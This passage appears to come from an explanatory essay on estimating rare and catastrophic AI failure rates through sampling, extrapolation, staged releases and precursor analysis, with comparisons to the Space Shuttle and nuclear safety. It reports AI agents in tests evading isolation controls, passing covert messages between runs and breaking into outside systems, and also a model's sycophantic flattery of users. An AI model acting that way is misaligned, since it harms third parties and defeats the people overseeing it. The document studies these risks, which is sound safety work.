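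Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^(−6)), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^(−4)). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about one in 460 (10^(−2.67)), and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 requests would probably have found nothing.

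Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

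The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error was below two percentage points. A developer using such a forecast to decide whether to expand deployment would still need a wide safety margin.

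Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities. A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per request and checked each for a key term, such as the name of an ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would produce such an answer more than half the time.

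The researchers think the method could extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because small errors in the fitted line matter more the further it extends. In the example above, about one request in 2.4 billion would produce the harmful behaviour at least half the time. A service with a billion requests a day would receive such a request every two or three days. If the exponent shrank by a fifth instead of a third with each tenfold increase, the service would receive one about every thousand years. Ten requests may not be enough to tell these two trends apart.

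The method also assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting representative requests from past traffic or a small beta, which seems a better use of a beta than just counting failures. A developer could take the 600,000 requests in the example, find those most likely to produce harm, and send each one to the model many times. One day's traffic of a billion requests would be about 1,700 times as large as this sample, while the main tests went up to 900 times the sample size. The beta would still lack attackers who change their requests after seeing how the model responds, and Jones and colleagues did not test for them.

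*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by assuming that a given share of users are attackers and estimating how often their attacks will succeed. The estimates had an average error of 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The method needs labelled examples of successful attacks, so it is less useful for attacks nobody has seen.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

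Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a single answer can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as for help writing an email to steal someone's bank details, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

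| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from about five to about 232, or 74% of the requests. One harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to count, so the share of answers that were harmful could be much lower. A service that received such a request 10,000 times would still probably give at least one harmful answer.

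An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. But it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate for that model was at most about one in 50,000. This suggests that most of the increase for Llama was real, unless the judge made many more mistakes with Llama's answers.

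Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a version of the model whose internal activity they have altered to make it less likely to refuse, which gives similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A safe answer in a beta is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer safely when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

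### Newer estimators and the access they need

Other methods published in 2026 can measure even rarer failures, but they need different levels of access to the model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) covers failures that developers have tried to train out of a model. The method compares the model's word probabilities before and after that training, then shifts them in the opposite direction to the training until failures are common enough to count. It then extrapolates from the trend in the failure rate to estimate the rate in the real model.

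In one test, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%, when the model was 5.5 steps away from its safety-trained version. If each step back toward that version divided the failure rate by five, the safety-trained model's rate would be 0.12/5^5.5, or about 1.7 in 100,000. Measuring that rate directly could take hundreds of thousands of answers.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, then use importance sampling to correct the estimate for that change. For one class of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

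*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only prompts and the model's responses. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, creates variations on them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one response in ten passes each of four successive thresholds, a response extreme enough to pass all four has a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000.

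| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | Short pieces of code written by one small model | The trend may not continue back to the real model |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights, which the method retrains | Models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | Covers one fixed prompt at a time |
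| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses only | 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Artificial prompts, and only very long or repetitive responses |

An outside auditor could use the last method on a commercial model, but Eshra and colleagues caution that its probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The other two methods come closer to measuring a real failure rate, but usually only the developer can run them on a leading commercial model.

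All such methods can miss failures that differ from the ones they find. Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases. On one coding task, though, the altered model produced none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote, so importance sampling put the failure rate at about one-seventieth of its true value. Extrapolating the trend worked well on that task but gave about one-eighth of the true value on another. The researchers could identify these errors only because they had also counted the real model's failures, a count that a developer would usually be trying to avoid.

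*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that some methods return an estimate of exactly zero when their search finds no failures. An estimate of zero could easily pass a safety gate. In the paper's tests on small models, the best method depended on how much weight each kind of error was given, and a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were given more weight. For a severe harm, a developer should probably prefer that kind of method and accept more false alarms.

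### A flattering model that passed its user tests

A beta can also miss a common problem if nobody measures it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

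Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results looked good, as did most of its automated tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

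A larger test using the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because people often like flattery. Thumbs-up ratings were among those measures, and the update's training had also rewarded answers that received them. The test therefore partly measured whether the training had achieved its goal, and gave little independent evidence that the goal was good.

Measuring the right thing would have required very little exposure. Suppose reviewers judged 5% of the old model's answers and 10% of the new model's to be too flattering. About 430 answers from each version would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power, according to the formula for canary releases.

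OpenAI began the full release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a quick reversal left many people exposed for several days.

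OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user ratings are good. It also planned an optional early test phase for people willing to give direct feedback. This would help with problems that users recognise, but people who enjoy flattery may not report it. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A beta can't reveal harms from uses that become common only after it ends.

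### Two weeks before a model helps build the next one

An AI company can also restrict what a new model does, instead of who uses it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company cited safety concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such laws.

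The wait could delay when each model starts to speed up work on the next, and give people time to find faults before the model can pass them on. The delay is modest. If a company released a new frontier model every three months, 14 days would be about 15% of the time between releases, and researchers could presumably keep using the previous model.

How much the company learns depends on what the model does during those two weeks. Suppose staff give it 10,000 other tasks a day and see no serious incident. After 140,000 tasks, the incident rate could still be as high as one in 47,000. At that rate, 100,000 research tasks a day would lead to about two serious incidents daily.

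The 140,000 tasks would also differ from the work the company is worried about, because the model would not be used for that work during the wait. A model could be reliable when it writes ordinary software and still cut corners when it designs another model's training. Simulated research tasks could fill part of this gap, though the simulation may not be able to produce the fault.

A two-week beta is long enough to find many common faults. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within three days of its release, but the model had hundreds of millions of users, far more than a limited beta would. A fault that occurs once a month on average has only a 37% chance of appearing in 14 days, and one that develops over a month-long project cannot appear in that time.

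Critics want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely, and two uneventful weeks with one model would provide little evidence about that.

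The wait before expansion would be a more informative test of a particular model if it ended after a set amount of relevant use instead of a set number of days. At 10,000 tasks a day, it would take 30 days without an incident to rule out a rate of one incident in 100,000 tasks, assuming staff noticed every incident.

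## Why can field experience not bound a single catastrophe?

If a serious incident happened on day 20 of such a wait, the company could stop, find the cause and start counting again. But some harms are unacceptable even once because they allow no second attempt, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, or AI systems seizing control of something that people could not take back.

The zero-failure gates in earlier sections work because most unacceptable systems produce an event and fail. When the event is a catastrophe, those systems fail the gate only after causing one. Suppose a government will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year that any given copy of a system causes a catastrophe. Confirming that a system meets this limit takes 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Running 1,000 copies at once shortens the wait to 30 years, but a system at the limit would still cause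 three catastrophes on average in that time.

A smaller stage carries less risk, but the team also learns less from it. Let q be the probability that the system has a catastrophic flaw, and f the chance that such a flaw causes the catastrophe during the stage. The risk of the stage is then qf. If nothing happens, the probability of a flaw falls to

q′ = q(1 − f)/(1 − qf)

The drop, q − q′, equals qf × (1 − q′), which is always slightly less than qf. So a clean stage cannot lower the probability of a flaw by more than the risk of catastrophe it carried. To lower that probability from 1% to 0.1%, a team would have to run about a 0.9% risk of catastrophe.

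A long record of past use without a catastrophe is real evidence, whoever took the risk. But the argument that people will use the system anyway, so collecting evidence adds no extra risk, does not justify a stage whose main purpose is to collect it.

### Copies that fail together

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so all copies share the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a 10% chance that a deployment stage includes whatever triggers it. If the stage passes without incident, the probability of the flaw falls only from 1% to 0.9% (0.01 × 0.9/0.999). More requests, even a billion, would lower it further only if they made the trigger more likely to occur during the stage.

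Kaur's correction for related prompts gives a similar result. A billion uses with a correlation of just 0.001 with each other provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent uses. If they are perfectly correlated, they count as a single trial, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate after one trial without a failure is 95%.

Shared causes also undermine calculations that multiply failure rates. At the limit for 120-minute flights, two independent engine failures would coincide about once in 100 million flight-hours. If just 1% of shutdowns had a cause that stopped both engines, such as contaminated fuel, a double failure would happen once in two million flight-hours, or 50 times as often. There would be a 94% chance that the required service record of 125,000 flight-hours included no such double failure.

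AI developers face the same problem when they combine safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. If one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness they share, about 1,000 times as many attacks get through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether current AI safety techniques fail independently or share such weaknesses.

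Even separate test runs may not be independent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in supposedly separate runs had found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share discoveries and continue each other's work. A count of runs would therefore have overstated the number of independent trials.

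Many faults depend on the details of a request, and a record of a billion varied requests is good evidence against them because it covers a great many details. It is weak evidence against a flaw triggered by a condition that all copies of the system meet at once, such as a new tool or a change in the outside world. A policy change triggered Google's 2025 outage in this way.

### A risk that grows

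The statistics of clean records assume a constant event rate, but a system's power to do harm can increase. If the risk of a catastrophe doubles every year, the first ten years together carry 1,023 times the first year's risk (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512), and the eleventh year alone carries 1,024 times. Ten clean years then justify about as much confidence in the next year as they would in the next ten if the risk were constant.

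Some risks rise abruptly when a model gains a new ability. A model that can't break into a well-defended network will never cause harm that way, however often people ask it to, so its clean record is no evidence about a more capable successor. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face incident, which would make those abilities available to people with different motives and fewer safeguards.

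Attackers also change how often harmful requests occur. A harmful request might come up by chance once in ten billion uses, but once an attacker discovers and publishes it, thousands of people could send it the same day.

Risks can also fall as engineers learn from experience. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, found that the chance of losing a new type of rocket typically halved after about 40 flights. But it fell because engineers removed each hidden danger after a failure revealed it. The American Delta rocket started out with few hidden dangers largely because its predecessor, Thor, had failed in five of its first ten launches. A developer can't plan to learn this way if the first failure is intolerable.

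Safety is also not guaranteed to improve with experience. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used three decades of experience to estimate the Space Shuttle's risk at different dates. The risk changed in steps, mostly after accidents, and sometimes rose. According to Benjamin and colleagues, one change raised the total risk by about 80%. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA had stopped using the chemical Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, and more debris then struck the spacecraft.

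### Histories that someone survived to record

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no one to record them. Anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low, so survival seems to provide no information about the risk.

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that our survival is evidence of low risk even though we could not have observed our own extinction. Suppose the risk of extinction was either zero or 50% per century, and both were equally likely at the start. After ten centuries of survival, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of zero, because survival was that much more likely if there was no risk. Thomas argues that a Martian who watched Earth from safety would see the same record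 and should draw the same conclusion.

Thomas also considers events that might be fatal, such as volcanic eruptions with a 10% chance of ending all life. In the Poisson model, if the expected number of eruptions is μ, the chance of having k eruptions and surviving them all is

e^(−μ) × μ^k/k! × 0.9^k

The last factor does not depend on μ, so it does not affect the estimate of μ. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel.

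Choosing a sample by its outcome creates a real bias. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, though they would be if the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young. Likewise, if 20 companies each have a 10% chance of a ruinous accident, about 18 will survive. A regulator who inspects only the survivors will find about 18 clean records and no sign of the 10% risk.

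Thomas seems right about the logic, which makes survivorship the weakest of these arguments against relying on field experience. But even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, a new technology has very little of it. After ten years without a catastrophe, the exact upper bound on the chance of one is still 26% per year.

### Errors in the argument itself

A safety analysis might conclude that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and give the full probability as

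P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind a published risk estimate of about one in a billion is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which accounts for almost all of the total and makes it about 1,000 times the published figure.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish three kinds of flaw: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model built from it, and a mistake in the calculation. If each had a one in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one would be about three in 1,000. Long use doesn't always expose such mistakes. Programmers used a standard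 search routine in Java for nine years before anyone found an error that appears only with very large lists.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that an uncertain estimate could as easily be too high as too low. The correction for uncertainty matters less for larger estimates, where adding one in a million to a risk of 10%, for example, barely changes it.

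Benjamin and colleagues compared some predictions with what happened. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. They involved poor control-room instruments and unforeseen actions by operators, which the study did not cover.

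One suggestion for new technology developed under heavy schedule pressure is to assume that unknown risks are about four times as large as the known ones, and up to nine times as large in extreme cases. A calculated risk of one in 1,000 would then become a total risk of one in 200, or one in 100 in extreme cases. These multipliers come from systems that failed often enough to measure, so they may be far too small for a claim of one in a billion.

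### Twenty-four successful flights

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew, which put the exact 95% upper bound on its loss rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per flight. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100, while NASA's management put it at one in 100,000. According to a news report quoted on the forum collectSPACE, a 2011 NASA study put the risk, in hindsight, at one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16. The table shows how likely the clean record was under each estimate.

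| Source of the estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% |
| NASA, in hindsight | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 7% |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but the clean record was only about 1.3 times as likely under one as under the other. It could not settle the disagreement. Confirming management's figure would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years. The upper bound of 12%, which might have looked absurdly cautious in 1985, was close to NASA's later estimate. (That estimate has the benefit of knowing about both Shuttle accidents, and Benjamin and colleagues cite a slightly lower figure of one in 12 for the first flight.)

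A detailed risk model would have helped only partly. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that the real risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what such a model would have predicted from the dangers known then. Hamlin found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

There had been warnings, however, on several earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals, or O-rings, in the booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor of three, because the design has already failed. Reviewers treated each safe return as evidence that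 the erosion was acceptable, and their standards gradually slipped.

### Counting near misses

The seals also suggest the best reply to the arguments above, that a team can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from lesser failures. Feynman wrote that if the chance of losing a Shuttle was not tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures, and ordinary statistics could then give a reasonable estimate of that chance. A *precursor* is a lesser event like these that shares part of the causal path to the severe event. If a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, a team can count the failures of each one without waiting for them all to fail together.

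Nuclear regulators have analysed accident precursors for decades. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the American programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reports from power plants and calculates the chance that each event, combined with further failures, would have led to severe reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

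Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply. If each of two backup generators has a one in 100 chance of failing, and staff have a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. For a real loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July 2024, the NRC estimated the chance at four in a million (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

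The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 of them exceeded the threshold. The last column below is the number of events in each band multiplied by the band's lowest chance of core damage.

| Chance of core damage, given the event | Events | Minimum expected core-damage accidents |
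|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 0.00003 |

On this minimum count, three events account for about 84% of the total. Similarly, in Hunter's data for 2015 to 2024, two of 74 precursors account for about 65% of the risk. Precursors provide far more data than accidents, but an estimate of the total risk can still depend on two or three of them. A fall in the number of minor precursors is therefore weak evidence that the risk of an accident has fallen.

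An AI developer could use the same approach. Suppose a filter misses 20 dangerous requests in every million requests, and a second safeguard fails to stop one in 100 of the dangerous requests that reach it. If the safeguards fail independently, the model gives a dangerous answer once in five million requests. Confirming that rate directly would take 15 million requests without a dangerous answer. The developer can measure the two failure rates separately with much less exposure, and can test the second safeguard on planted requests that would do no harm.

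### When does a precursor predict the catastrophe?

The calculation depends on the chance that the remaining safeguards fail after the precursor occurs. If 5% of the requests that get past the filter also get past the second safeguard, because both have the same blind spot, dangerous answers will be five times as common as estimated. The team has to test the second safeguard on requests that got past the first, since an ordinary sample may not include the difficult ones.

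Counting precursors also helps only if the catastrophe follows the path that the team is watching. A count of filter failures can't be used to estimate the risk that someone steals the model's weights, because a thief doesn't need to get past the filter. Benjamin and colleagues point out that both Shuttle accidents arose from complex interactions between parts, which tests of separate parts tend not to reveal. The risk from a model that behaved well only while people could stop it would be even harder to estimate, since the model might produce no precursors until it was too late to stop it.

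Finally, someone has to notice the precursor and act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using their improvised message system and reaching the internet without permission more than a month before the breach. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The later intrusion used the same kinds of behaviour, so these precursors did predict it.

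The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had not realised that the test machines could reach the internet, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Before the review, these runs would have appeared free of incidents.

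Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of the risk in public use. The models were instructed to break into simulated systems, and Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards, which it says would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents also shared a cause, the unnoticed internet connection, and four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Anthropic's newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, while an older one continued. The company rightly cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

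OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot". The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can defeat some technical controls, which is one step on several possible paths to a catastrophe. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would also require estimating how likely the remaining steps are. Nuclear regulators have detailed models of each plant for making such estimates, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

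### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment*, by the researcher Paul Christiano, offers a way to tell which failures a team can safely learn about through use. It calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over long periods. Those periods must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can then correct bad behaviour in new conditions before anything irreversible happens.

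Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

Ignoring constant factors, the average loss per decision is then at most ρk/√T, a bound that shrinks as use continues. If a bad decision costs at most $10 (ρ) and retraining takes 1,000 decisions (k), the average loss is at most about $1 after 100 million decisions (T) and 10 cents after ten billion. Mathematicians have proved such bounds only for systems simpler than neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the bound is useless.

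Most failures described in earlier sections, such as slow video starts or rude answers, are low-stakes in this sense, so gates based on field experience suit them well. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate, harder-to-define half of the alignment problem.

Developers can move some failures from one half to the other. Requiring human approval for irreversible actions reduces ρ, and faster monitoring and shutdown reduce k. But Christiano warns that a world where every decision is low-stakes could still become very dangerous. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, conditions might deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming by itself.

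### Evidence that does not wait for a catastrophe

A developer can test for a catastrophic flaw in an isolated environment, where the flaw should do no harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists, and the test has a 90% chance of revealing it if it does. Passing the test lowers the probability of the flaw to about 0.1%. Getting the same reduction from field use would require accepting a 0.9% risk of catastrophe. But the isolation has to hold, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during tests that should have been isolated.

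The record of similar systems can also help. Feynman cited an estimate that about one in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed, based on 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. He thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that careful part selection and inspection might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. This record made management's figure of one in 100,000 implausible before the first Shuttle flew. He also praised testing materials and small parts before larger assemblies, because engineers learn how each part fails while failures are still inexpensive.

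Other evidence concerns what a system can do. If a model has no access to a power grid's controls, the evidence that it can't directly shut down the grid comes from how the connections are designed and from attempts to bypass them. The developer has to check this again whenever the model becomes more capable or gains access to new tools.

None of these arguments is certain, but they can reinforce one another. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the part of the risk that comes from mistakes. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If both rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 100 times as high. So a containment test and a limit on the system's access make a better pair than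 two tests built on the same simulator.

Experts will still have to judge many of these probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about AI with the decision to launch Challenger, points out that the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. It argues that rough and disputed estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Critics worry that this reasoning could be used to forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh its tiny probability. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.
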